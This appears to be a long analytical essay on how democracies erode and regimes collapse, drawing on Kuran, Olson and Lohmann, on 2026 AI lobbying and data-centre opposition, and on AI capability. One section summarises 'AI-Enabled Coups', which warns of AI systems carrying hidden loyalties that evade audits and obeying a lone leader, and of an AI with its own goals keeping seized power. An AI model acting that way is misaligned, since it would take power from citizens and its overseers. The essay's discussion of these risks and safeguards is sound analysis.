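At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television. A military decree soon banned all political activity, including parliament's, and put the media under military control. Soldiers flew to the National Assembly by helicopter and broke into the building, where staff had piled furniture against the doors.

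Under the South Korean constitution, the president must end martial law if a majority of all 300 members of parliament demand it. Members rushed to the building, and some climbed the fence because police were blocking the gates. At about one o'clock in the morning, all 190 members who had got inside voted to end martial law, including 18 from President Yoon's own party. Yoon agreed to lift it at about half past four. Parliament impeached him eleven days after he had declared martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

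Several things made this possible. Yoon had announced his move on television, so nobody had to work out whether he had crossed a line. The constitution let 151 legislators stop him with one vote, and many of them lived or worked near the National Assembly. Phones and broadcasters were still working, so thousands of citizens soon surrounded the building. Older Koreans also remembered the martial law of 1980, when soldiers killed large numbers of protesters in the city of Gwangju.

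The soldiers hesitated too. Officers who controlled the airspace over Seoul delayed the helicopters for more than half an hour because nobody had told them the purpose of the flight. A special forces general later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out of the chamber, and that he had not passed on the order. If they had not hesitated, fewer than 151 members might have reached their seats.

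This response relied on earlier preparation, as did the emergency laws that some parliaments have passed in a day. The rule that stopped Yoon dated from the democratic constitution of 1987. A similar vote could not have stopped Orbán, because he controlled parliament.

### A coup without supporters

Prats in 1973, the German bank officials in 1920 and the South Korean officers all slowed or stopped a takeover by refusing to take part. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could make such people unnecessary. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through a society. If AI systems and robots could do all their work, a very small group might seize power and keep it without anyone else's consent.

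"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A leader might make the AI systems working in the army and civil service obey him alone. Someone inside an AI company might build in a hidden loyalty that the buyer's tests fail to detect. Or a few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plot against everyone else. All three depend on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and no such AI existed when the paper was written. The paper does not estimate how many leaders would want to try.

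Suppose, for illustration, that a plot fails if anyone asked to help refuses, and that each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. With 100 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. With ten people it is about 60 per cent. Real soldiers copy one another, as Singh found, so their refusals are not independent, and about half of real coups succeed with far more than 100 participants. But the direction of the effect is the one Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a plot that needs fewer people is more likely to succeed.

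Proposed safeguards would have developers train AI systems to obey the law and outside auditors check them for hidden loyalties. Armies would buy from several suppliers, and no single person would direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Under such rules, AI might refuse an illegal order more reliably than frightened conscripts would, but power would then lie with whoever can change the rules.

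### Objections to the AI coup argument

A lack of legitimacy is one obstacle to dismantling a democracy, because a ruler whom nobody accepts has to deal with strikes, tax evasion and hostile neighbours. Davidson and colleagues argue that replacing workers with AI could make strikes ineffective, but this is plausible only once the replacement is nearly complete. Until then, judges, legislators and generals can refuse to hand over ministries and weapons, or keep some functions in human hands. The obstacle is therefore strong now and would weaken with each function that a state automates.

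Plotters also need physical control. Software can't hold a parliament building or guard prisoners, and no army has yet replaced its soldiers with machines. The computers that run AI sit in known places and need electricity, so opponents could cut them off. Davidson and colleagues accept that their military scenario requires robots able to replace human soldiers. They add that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army did not intervene, so a plotter would not need to automate the whole army.

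A company or government attempting a coup would also face rivals with capable AI of their own, and Davidson and colleagues agree that the danger is much greater if one developer is far ahead. But rivals can help only if they notice in time and have a lawful way to intervene, and a competing company has no special right to defend a constitution by force. Rivals might also make a deal with the new ruler, as many foreign governments did with Pinochet.

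A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on the online summary, *AI-enabled coups*, points out that someone who uses AI to take over a country can't easily use people to oversee it at the same time. An AI with its own goals might then keep the power for itself. This risk should deter a careful plotter, but it makes a reckless one more dangerous.

### What AI would speed up

AI would more plausibly speed up the gradual erosion of a democracy than a coup. A coup already takes only hours, so AI could save little time. It might change how many people a coup needs and how long the new ruler lasts, but both effects depend on machines that do not yet exist. Erosion takes years, and much of it is office work, such as drafting laws, finding gaps in old ones, monitoring critics and producing propaganda. Nord and colleagues find that media censorship is the most common tactic,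 used in 32 of the 44 countries where democracy is declining. Elected leaders already have lawful authority over officials and budgets, so they could use AI without a secret plot.

Faster erosion would threaten elections most. A decline that takes ten years will usually include at least two national elections, each a chance to stop it. If AI made the process five times as fast, it would take two years, and a new government with a four-year term could complete it before the next national election. In Hungary, the opposition lost three elections held under Orbán's rules before winning one.

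Some of the delay in dismantling a democracy has nothing to do with office work. Orbán could move quickly because he had a two-thirds majority, which AI could give a leader only by helping to win votes. Courts and opposition parties could also use AI, for example to check hundreds of pages of new law overnight. In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson hopes that democracies will use AI to decide and negotiate faster, which he prefers to giving one leader more power. But a ruling party would probably control what AI the courts and parliament could buy.

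Faster erosion would also be easier to see, since ten changes in a month look more like a coup than ten changes in eight years, but this helps only if voters object. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele took office in 2019, and in 2021 his party's new majority in the assembly dismissed the country's top constitutional judges on its first day. Nord and colleagues compare how fast the country's democracy declined in those two years to the speed of a military coup. The replacement judges let Bukele stand again despite a constitutional ban, and in 2024 he won about 85 per cent of the vote.

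## Why do some regimes collapse in weeks?

Nayib Bukele won 85 per cent of the vote in a secret ballot. Many rulers instead judge their support by rallies, party membership and open votes, which can mislead them badly. In November 1989 a congress of the Romanian Communist Party unanimously re-elected Nicolae Ceaușescu as its leader. He fled Bucharest a month later, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day.

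The economist Timur Kuran argues that revolutions can come as a surprise because of preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view one does not hold for fear of the consequences of being honest. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) points out that the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even people with excellent information. Early in 1917 Lenin told a Swiss audience that men of his age would not live to see the Russian revolution, which began within weeks. The CIA judged the Shah of Iran secure in September 1977, sixteen months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

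### How discontent stays hidden

In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which she shows to others. She knows that her own support will hardly affect who governs, so she chooses her public preference only by how it will affect her personally. Supporting a side brings company, favours and safety, and these grow as more people support it. But the further her public preference is from her private one, the more uncomfortable she feels.

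While nearly everybody publicly supports the government, someone who privately opposes it is worse off being honest than pretending. As the opposition grows, the balance shifts, and at some point she changes sides. The number of protesters she needs to see before joining them is her threshold. People who hate the government tend to have low thresholds, and its sincere supporters have high ones.

Suppose a town has ten people with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters before joining. If one of the 2s were a 1 instead, that person would join the first protester, the two of them would bring out the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten were protesting.

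The average threshold is 4.6 in the first town and 4.5 in the second, so a pollster who could measure it would think the towns almost identical. If all ten people had a threshold of 1, the average would be far lower, but still nobody would protest because nobody would go first. Slee (2012) traces such models to Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*. In a real city, thousands of people have similar thresholds, so one person rarely matters this much, but a small change in a whole group's thresholds can have the same effect.

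Kuran measures the "revolutionary potential" of a calm society by subtracting the share of people needed to start a self-sustaining protest from the share who would end up in opposition. If protest fades below 50 per cent support but grows to 80 per cent once it passes that point, the potential is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If it takes only 20 per cent to start a movement that everybody eventually joins, the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In both societies, the government has everyone's public support before any protest begins.

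Anger alone does not start a revolution. Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal: "No village has ever revolted merely because it was hungry." People also need a reason to think that others will join them or that dissent has become safer. Governments sometimes provide one by loosening controls. The Shah gave newspapers more freedom and allowed some open trials, partly to pre-empt President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign. This made it easier for Iranians to find out how many others opposed him.

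### Leipzig in 1989

About 500,000 East Germans took part in a revolt in June 1953, which Soviet troops crushed. According to *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997), the country then had no mass demonstrations until 1989. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, reports that around 500 people marched in Leipzig that January and police detained 53 of them. On 11 September police arrested 120 people outside St Nicholas' Church, which held prayers for peace every Monday. Many activists went to prison for several months, according to *September 25, 1989*, an account by the Leipzig museum Runde Ecke.

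The crowds grew anyway. The figures below come from bpb's *Montagsdemonstrationen 1989*, published by Germany's federal agency for civic education.

| Monday in 1989 | Crowd in Leipzig | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Activists demand freedom to travel |
| 25 September | 5,000–8,000 | The crowd marches to the city's ring road |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 | People first chant "We are the people" |
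| 9 October | 70,000 | Police and soldiers hold back |
| 16 October | 120,000 | East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, resigns two days later |
| 23 October | 300,000 | People protest against his successor, Egon Krenz |
| 6 November | Over 300,000 | The Berlin Wall opens three days later |

The risk to each marcher fell as the crowd grew. In January the police detained about one marcher in ten. If they had detained 500 people on 9 October, that would have been fewer than one marcher in a hundred.

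Still, many people expected a massacre that evening, four months after the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing. Hospitals cleared wards and stocked extra blood, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm. The commanders in Leipzig had no precise orders from Berlin and faced far more people than they had expected, so they withdrew their forces.

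On 18 October, the Los Angeles Times' *E. German Rebels Lack Leaders* (1989) reported that diplomats were unsure whether the marchers could move the party leadership. Erich Honecker, the party leader, resigned that day. On 9 November, a party spokesman mistakenly announced that new travel rules applied immediately, and crowds gathered at the Berlin crossings until the guards let them through. East Germans held their first free election in March 1990, and their state ceased to exist on 3 October that year.

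Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) examines 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991. She argues that they revealed how bad the regime was through an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others do. In Kuran's account, East Germans who already disliked the government discovered that others did too, while Lohmann argues that they also learned about the government itself. She thinks a crowd matters most when it is larger than people expected and includes moderates, because everyone already knows that extremists will turn up. Her theory also explains why the marches slowly died out once they no longer revealed anything new.

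The crowd figures are less reliable than they appear. Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, found that four activists invented the number for 9 October when journalists telephoned for one. One suggested 50,000 and another 90,000, so they agreed on 70,000. In later weeks, their contact in Berlin told them that the number had to be higher than the previous week's.

Opp measured the area that the Leipzig crowd filled on 9 October, 41,500 square metres, and judged from photographs that three or four people stood on each square metre, which gives 124,500 to 166,000 people. In a survey of Leipzig residents a year later, 26 per cent said they had been there. Lohmann objects to such surveys because people answered after they knew the protests had succeeded, but Opp's area calculation does not depend on their answers. If Opp is right, at least as many people marched on 9 October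 as the usual count gives for the following Monday, so the usual counts make the weekly growth look smoother than it was. The crowd still grew enormously between early September and early October.

Organised opposition groups did little to produce these crowds. Gareth Dale's study of East Germany in 1989 includes the recollection of an activist who learned from a friend that workers at a machine factory would march on Monday whatever her group did. This fits the threshold model well, but fits less well with Kuran's emphasis on leaders who expose a regime's weakness.

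### Crowds and soldiers

| Country | Start | Ruler's fall | Time taken | What the armed forces did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | January 1978, protests in Qom | 16 January 1979 | 12 months | Declared themselves neutral in February 1979 |
| East Germany | 25 September 1989 | 18 October 1989 | 23 days | Held back in Leipzig |
| Tunisia | 17 December 2010, a street vendor sets himself on fire | 14 January 2011 | 28 days | The army did not save the president |
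| Syria | 27 November 2024, a rebel offensive | 8 December 2024 | 11 days | Many units abandoned their positions |
| Madagascar | 25 September 2025, protests over water and power cuts | 14 October 2025 | 19 days | An elite unit joined the protesters |

In all five cases the ruler lost the armed forces' protection. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, fell to a rebel army after thirteen years of civil war, a type of conflict that Kuran's paper excludes. But thresholds may still explain why the Syrian army disintegrated in eleven days, because soldiers who see the next unit leave have a strong reason to leave too. Assad's allies were also weaker by then, since Russia was fighting in Ukraine and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had just fought a war with Israel.

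In Madagascar, the military unit that turned against President Andry Rajoelina had helped bring him to power in 2009. One of the unit's colonels replaced him, so the result was as much a coup as a popular revolution.

Large crowds have failed where soldiers and police stayed loyal. Protesters occupied Beijing's central square for seven weeks in 1989 before the army cleared it. In 2020 more than 100,000 people marched repeatedly in Minsk against a rigged election, but Alexander Lukashenko kept power in Belarus. The best comparison is between East Germany in 1953 and in 1989. More people joined the 1953 revolt than marched in Leipzig on any Monday in 1989, but Soviet troops crushed the revolt, whereas in 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept his troops in their barracks.

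*Uncivil Society*, a history of 1989, emphasizes the collapse of the communist establishment. It also reports the common claims that Romania had a coup or a stolen revolution.

Kuran can accept much of this because his model gives influential people more weight. Suppose the only protester in the ten-person town is an army officer whose example counts as two. The two people with thresholds of 2 then join, and everyone else follows. Kuran notes that Khomeini told his followers not to attack the Shah's soldiers, even if the soldiers fired at them. In Petrograd in 1917, the experienced regiments were at the front, and the recruits who had replaced them changed sides. On this view, crowds matter largely because of what they persuade soldiers to do.

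Nobody can observe people's thresholds in advance. Asking people afterwards doesn't solve this, since Kuran expects them to exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime. Macy and Evtushenko list related models of other unexpected events, including audience booing, crime sprees and failed share offerings. A model that can explain so many events after they happen rules out very little beforehand. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tests Kuran's account in computer simulations, which can show that the mechanism works but not that it brought down any real government.

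Kuran's theory predicts that calm streets and public displays of loyalty are poor evidence of a regime's strength. He does not claim to predict when a regime will fall, and he titled a later article *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995).

### What came after

The five countries took much longer to build new institutions than to remove their rulers, except where they could adopt existing ones. Less than a year after the Wall opened, East Germans joined a state that already had working courts, parties and a currency. But Dieter Segert argues in the German politics journal APuZ (2019) that joining so quickly wasted opportunities for the whole of Germany.

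Tunisians took three years to agree on a democratic constitution, and in 2021 President Kais Saied suspended the parliament it had created. Syria's new leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, signed a temporary constitution in March 2025 that allowed five years for the transition. That month, fighters, some of them from government forces, killed more than a thousand people, mostly from Assad's Alawite minority. The colonel who took power in Madagascar promised elections within two years.

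Iranians approved an Islamic republic by referendum ten weeks after the Shah left. The new government then imprisoned or executed thousands of people who had marched against the Shah, and closed the universities for two years. Kuran explains such purges with the same theory. New rulers have just seen how quickly public support can vanish, and they know that some of their own supporters joined late and insincerely. A fast collapse may therefore make the next government more repressive.

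A ruler's fall is only the beginning of political adjustment. It may take people weeks to remove someone who has gained too much power, but it can take them years to create rules that stop the next person from doing the same.

### Would better monitoring prevent surprises?

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million people. It watched the Leipzig protests closely and reported them to Berlin, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi records. In June 1989 it counted some 2,500 active opponents, the people with the lowest thresholds for open opposition, but it could not tell how many others would follow them.

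Researchers can measure hidden opinions with a list experiment, in which they give people a short list of names and ask only how many of those people they support. Half the respondents get a list that also includes the ruler, and the difference between the two groups' average answers gives an estimate of his real support. In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach and colleagues used this method in Russia in early 2015. Support for Vladimir Putin was above 80 per cent when people were asked directly and less than ten points lower in the list experiment, so his popularity was mostly genuine at the time.

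But even someone who knew everyone's private opinions could not always predict a revolt. Lohmann gives the example of ten people who can overthrow a government if at least three of them protest. All ten want change, but protesting requires a different sacrifice from each, and each knows only her own. She joins if the chance that her participation decides the outcome is worth the sacrifice.

The same ten people could settle into either of two patterns, depending only on what they expect of one another. In one, everybody expects the others to stay at home, so nobody protests. In the other, each person protests with a probability of about 28 per cent, as the others expect, and the government has a 57 per cent chance of falling. The tipping point between the two patterns is a probability of about 3.6 per cent. Protest dwindles to nothing if people expect less than that, and grows towards 28 per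 cent if they expect somewhat more.

Governments can influence people's expectations about how many others will protest without knowing anyone's private views. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that might bring people together in the streets. In the model's terms, the censors tolerated private discontent but hid how many people were ready to act.

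AI can also make it riskier to be among the first to protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues compared Chinese police contracts for facial recognition with news reports of local unrest. They found that police bought more of the technology after unrest. Fine weather usually brings out more protesters, but this effect was smaller where police had already bought more facial recognition, which suggests that the technology deters people. The evidence comes from one country whose police were already powerful, and news reports miss many small protests. Fewer protests also don't necessarily mean less discontent.

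Protests surprised China's government in November 2022 despite its surveillance cameras. After a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi, crowds in many cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against strict Covid rules. Police used phone data to track down participants and the protests ended within days, but the government dropped most of the rules in early December. Surveillance probably helped to stop the protests from growing, but it did not prevent this concession.

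AI could change this balance further. The Stasi needed people to read letters and listen to calls, whereas language models can read millions of messages cheaply. If a government can reliably identify the first few protesters, everybody's threshold rises and a movement may never start. Kuran's theory allows two outcomes after that. Discontent may build up unseen, so that a failure of the surveillance system or a split in the army sets off a larger uprising, or it may fade. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies*, a summary of Kuran's later book, describes how people who never hear a forbidden opinion may eventually stop holding it.

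The effect of measuring public opinion depends largely on who sees the results. Anonymous polls with public results would let people learn how many others agreed with them without risking arrest, and would give a ruler reason to make concessions before a crisis. Secret monitoring gives that knowledge only to the government, which can make concessions or arrest people before they find one another.

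## Does fast change favour organised incumbents or the wider public?

A company that builds a new technology, like a government that secretly monitors opinion, has a head start over everyone else, including its customers, workers and regulators. This suggests that fast change favours organised incumbents, small groups such as ruling parties, ministries and large firms that already hold power and can easily act together. Diffuse publics, large groups whose members each have little at stake and find it hard to act together, would lose out. But new technologies have also ruined many incumbents, and in 2026 American towns blocked data centres that very rich companies wanted to build.

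### Why small groups organise first

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people with a shared interest often fail to act on it. Olson (2008) explains why in *Collective action*, a summary of his theory. When a campaign would benefit everyone in a group, each member does better by leaving the effort to the others. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of what his own effort wins, while in a group of a million each gets a millionth.

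Suppose a new rule would each year bring five AI companies $100 million apiece and cost 100 million citizens $6 apiece. The rule does more harm than good, because the citizens lose $600 million and the companies gain $500 million. Still, any one of the companies would be willing to pay for a $20 million lobbying campaign by itself. The citizens could match that campaign for 20 cents each, but few will bother, because each contribution adds only a hundred-millionth of the fund and people who give nothing would share in a victory anyway.

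Large groups can organise if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties for individual members. A union may make membership a condition of a job, and a doctors' association may offer journals and referrals. People with more education and status usually have more of these incentives, so doctors and lawyers tend to organise before skilled workers, and skilled workers before unskilled ones, as happened among British unions. Unemployed people have no workplace to picket and are not organised anywhere.

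Olson adds that groups usually need "quite some time" to overcome these difficulties, so speed matters. Suppose companies need three months to organise and the workers affected need five years. If a shift in power takes twenty years to become hard to undo, the workers are organised for the last fifteen. If it takes four years, the shift is already hard to undo by the time they organise.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom writes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", and her own research showed that it is too strong. She found that many of the farmers she studied who shared irrigation water, and villagers who shared forests and fishing grounds, made and enforced rules without help from a government. They typically knew one another and expected to go on living together. Neighbours may therefore organise much faster than Olson's theory suggests, but a country's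 taxpayers lack that advantage.

### How a short advantage could last

Organised groups can also undo reforms they failed to prevent. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a country that changes who holds de jure (formal) political power. The elite then has more reason to invest in de facto (actual) power, for example by lobbying or bribery, and this can partly or fully cancel the reform. In their "captured democracy", elections continue but economic policy still favours the elite. In the American South, Black men gained a constitutional right to vote in 1870. By the early 1900s, white politicians had used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to keep most of them from voting, and Congress did not pass an effective remedy until 1965.

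Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an elite could gain a temporary spike in de facto power. Expecting to lose that power, the elite would use it to change the law, which would go on protecting them afterwards. British workers had the same reason to want the vote, since they could not threaten a revolt every year. A temporary spike can therefore help either an elite or the wider public, depending on who has it.

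An elite can turn a temporary technical lead into lasting control only if the lead also helps it in politics, it rewrites the rules before rivals catch up, and later governments find the new rules hard to change. Orbán met the last two conditions in Hungary with a new constitution and election law, although his advantage came from an election rather than technology.

Nobody has yet shown that AI gives anyone such a spike. Cunningham and colleagues mention the possibility in one sentence, and none of their models includes politics. They add that small differences in technical skill between AI companies could become large differences in power if progress accelerated.

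However, the companies have tried to secure favourable rules early. In 2025 lobbyists for several large technology firms supported a proposal in Congress to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected it that July by 99 votes to 1. If it had passed, the firms would have kept this protection for the full ten years unless Congress repealed it, however unpopular they became.

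### Incumbents who lose

Established groups often fear new technology and try to stop it. Mokyr, in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, attributes this resistance to people whose assets a new technique threatens and to intellectuals who oppose it on principle. They usually work outside the market, because a cheaper product would beat them there. Calestous Juma's 2016 book *Innovation and Its Enemies* collects many such cases, including margarine, a cheap rival to butter. American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax it in 1886, and Congress kept a tax on it until 1950.

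Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, tested how much lobbying by incumbents matters, using the spread of 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. Some technologies replace a similar older one, whose producers have something to protect, while others have no close predecessor. Political institutions that affect the cost of lobbying should matter more for the spread of the first kind, and Comin and Hobijn found that they did, by a large margin. The evidence is indirect, since they infer the lobbying from its expected effects.

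Their reasoning implies that speed weakens incumbents' resistance to new technology. If a new technology is only slightly better than the old one, a tax or a licence can keep customers with the old producers. If it is far better, customers want it despite the barriers. A profession that can hold back a mediocre AI system for twenty years may have only a year or two before a much better one arrives. Workers and citizens would also lose some time to adjust, because when a powerful industry slows a technology to protect itself, it slows it for everyone.

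Large organisations can also be slow to adopt new technology that would help them. An engineer at Kodak built a digital camera in 1975, but the company kept relying on film and filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This may mean that firms adapt slowly or that the AI of those years had little to offer them. Olson thought organised groups generally decide slowly and so hold back new technology.

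"Incumbents" therefore covers groups with different interests:

- **Governments in office** can use AI to monitor opponents and cut the cost of administration. But they may lose tax revenue from wages, and they may come to depend on companies that know more than their own officials.
- **Established firms** have customers, lawyers and lobbyists, but also products that AI could replace. Some protect themselves by buying into the new firms, as Microsoft did with OpenAI and Amazon and Google did with Anthropic.
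- **New firms** have little to protect at first and gain most from speed. They can become incumbents quickly. Anthropic dates only from 2021 and was paying for political advocacy within five years.

### Campaign money in 2026

Olson's theory predicts that the members of a group with the most at stake will pay for everyone else, and the new AI firms and their investors organised this way for the American elections of November 2026. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each.

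The industry was divided, though. Leading the Future wants a single set of light federal rules that would override state laws. A rival network, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei among Public First's donors, with a gift of $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. Both networks promote AI and get most of their money from technology sources, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

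Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million supporting him, and he lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", but his defeat is poor evidence that money decided the race, because the group backing him spent more.

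In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two races undecided at the time of the count, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. The comparison is misleading because Leading the Future mostly backed people in safe seats. Sledge calculates that the two networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Leading the Future's riskier choices did badly. It and a linked committee spent more than $4 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points.

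The networks may have pulled back because the industry had become unpopular, as the campaigners Sledge interviewed believe. They may also have thought that money has more effect in primaries, when few voters know the candidates, the reason given in UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. The director of one critical group, quoted in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, thinks the network wanted to scare lawmakers away from regulating AI at all. Counting election winners can't measure that effect, because it misses legislators who keep quiet to avoid a well-funded opponent.

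### What voters did

According to the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters in November thought AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. Shortly before the vote, HR NEWS had reported that people did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding it. These findings can be consistent, because many people will call an issue important when asked about it but would not put it first on a list.

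Miller and colleagues say unease about data centres helped Democrats win in Texas and Ohio, where many of the centres are being built. Democrats also won the House of Representatives in a strong national swing against the Republicans, so many of the industry's Republican allies would probably have lost anyway. The clearest gain for supporters of regulation is that Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California, won House seats.

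Voters did not need to overcome Olson's problem of organising a large group, because the election was already scheduled, polling stations were ready, and parties were looking for popular issues. The Chartists of the 1840s drew larger crowds relative to the population, but most of them had no vote. Where elections already exist, the public can punish an industry within months of turning against it, but only on fixed dates, and a new Congress still has to agree on a law.

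### Towns against data centres

Local opposition to data centres moved faster than national politics. In February 2026 the city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously to remove data centres from a redevelopment plan, less than two weeks after the proposal for one became public. More than 300 people had come to a room built for 80, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). Active opposition groups nationwide rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 in March 2026, and more than 300 local governments have since banned or paused construction.

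Estimates of the effect vary because researchers count different things. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* includes projects that are only delayed. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter. For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites a count by Relae, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites one by Heatmap Pro. Cunningham and colleagues take their figures from The Economist.

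| Who counted | Months of 2026 | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | January–March | Cancelled | At least 20 | Not given |
| Data Center Watch | January–March | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September | Stopped | 16, up from 7 a year before | $64 billion |
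| Heatmap Pro | July–September | Cancelled | Not given | About $130 billion |

Heatmap Pro estimates that at least $260 billion of projects were cancelled in the first nine months. It thinks the true total is higher, because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost. The estimate could also be too high, since developers announce some projects they would never have built. About half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were eventually cancelled.

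These victories mostly fit Olson's theory, because a data centre's noise, water use and effect on the landscape fall on a few thousand neighbours, who each have a lot to lose. According to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*, opposition has stopped or delayed more than a quarter of some 90 projects in the state, and a resident told reporters that a developer had offered households $10,000 each for their support. That is far more than the $6 per citizen in the invented example. Neighbours also know one another, as Ostrom's farmers did. Some industry commentators claim that national environmental funders are behind the local groups. If so, the groups are less spontaneous than they look, but outside money can't easily explain why Republicans and Democrats turn up to the same meetings.

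The residents' greatest advantage is that a developer needs their local government's permission. Seven of Relae's sixteen projects ended in a formal refusal, four in a zoning ban and five when the developer withdrew. In The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*, a consultant says operators spend heavily before they have a permit, so a community can badly damage a $10 billion project by refusing it. South Korean officials have gone further, announcing that new sites will need the consent of most residents within 200 metres.

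Refusing a data centre permit does not limit what AI companies may do with the models they already have. A developer can try another town, and the largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion in 2026 on data centres and AI. Developers have also begun to fight refusals and win some cases, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. A general ban on new construction might even protect the leading firms, since they already have data centres and their smaller rivals could not build any.

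### Who has to act first

Speed by itself favours neither side. It helps whichever side benefits if nothing happens, because the other side has to act to change the outcome. Three disputes about AI show how this effect combines with knowledge and organisation.

| | A data centre in a town | National rules for AI models | Firms hiring fewer beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows first | The developer, until it applies for a permit | AI companies, which test models privately | Employers |
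| Who can organise already | Neighbours and the council | Companies and large donors | Employers, and unions for existing staff |
| Who has to act | The developer, to get permission | The public, to get a law | Young people, to get a law or an agreement |
| Whether people can reopen the decision | Easily before construction, hardly afterwards | Yes, unless an early law blocks new ones | Slowly, once a generation has missed its training |

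Beginners who never get a job are in the weakest position. They may not know that an AI system is the reason, they have no workplace to meet in, and they can't strike. Hollywood's writers had none of these problems when they went on strike in 2023. Faster technological change would widen the gap between the two groups, because beginners would have less time to build a union.

Legislators can shift the burden of acting onto companies. Kornbluh (2026), a campaigner for stricter regulation, points out in the essay *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that American regulators face industry capture and slow procedures. She proposes strict deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses them, as Congress once required for hazardous waste. Companies often gain from delay now, but under such a law they would lose from it. A bill requiring developers to prove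 a model safe before release would have a similar effect, putting AI companies in roughly the position of someone applying to a town for a building permit.

Such rules can also leave the public stuck with poor defaults, because legislators would write them while they know least about the technology, and the firms that already meet them would have a reason to defend them against newcomers. An expiry date would force Congress to review the rules, but it would also give well-organised companies a scheduled chance to lobby for weaker ones.

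## How fast is AI advancing, and how fast is it spreading?

How long the public has to organise depends on how fast AI's capability (what the best models can do) and its diffusion (how widely AI is used) are growing. People often confuse the two. In 2026 capability has grown much faster than diffusion, although both are hard to measure.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR, a non-profit, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human times. If a model succeeds at 80 per cent of tasks that take people one hour, 50 per cent of those that take four hours and 20 per cent of those that take sixteen,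 its time horizon is four hours. The model may finish a four-hour task in minutes, and a four-hour horizon does not mean that it could do half of somebody's job.

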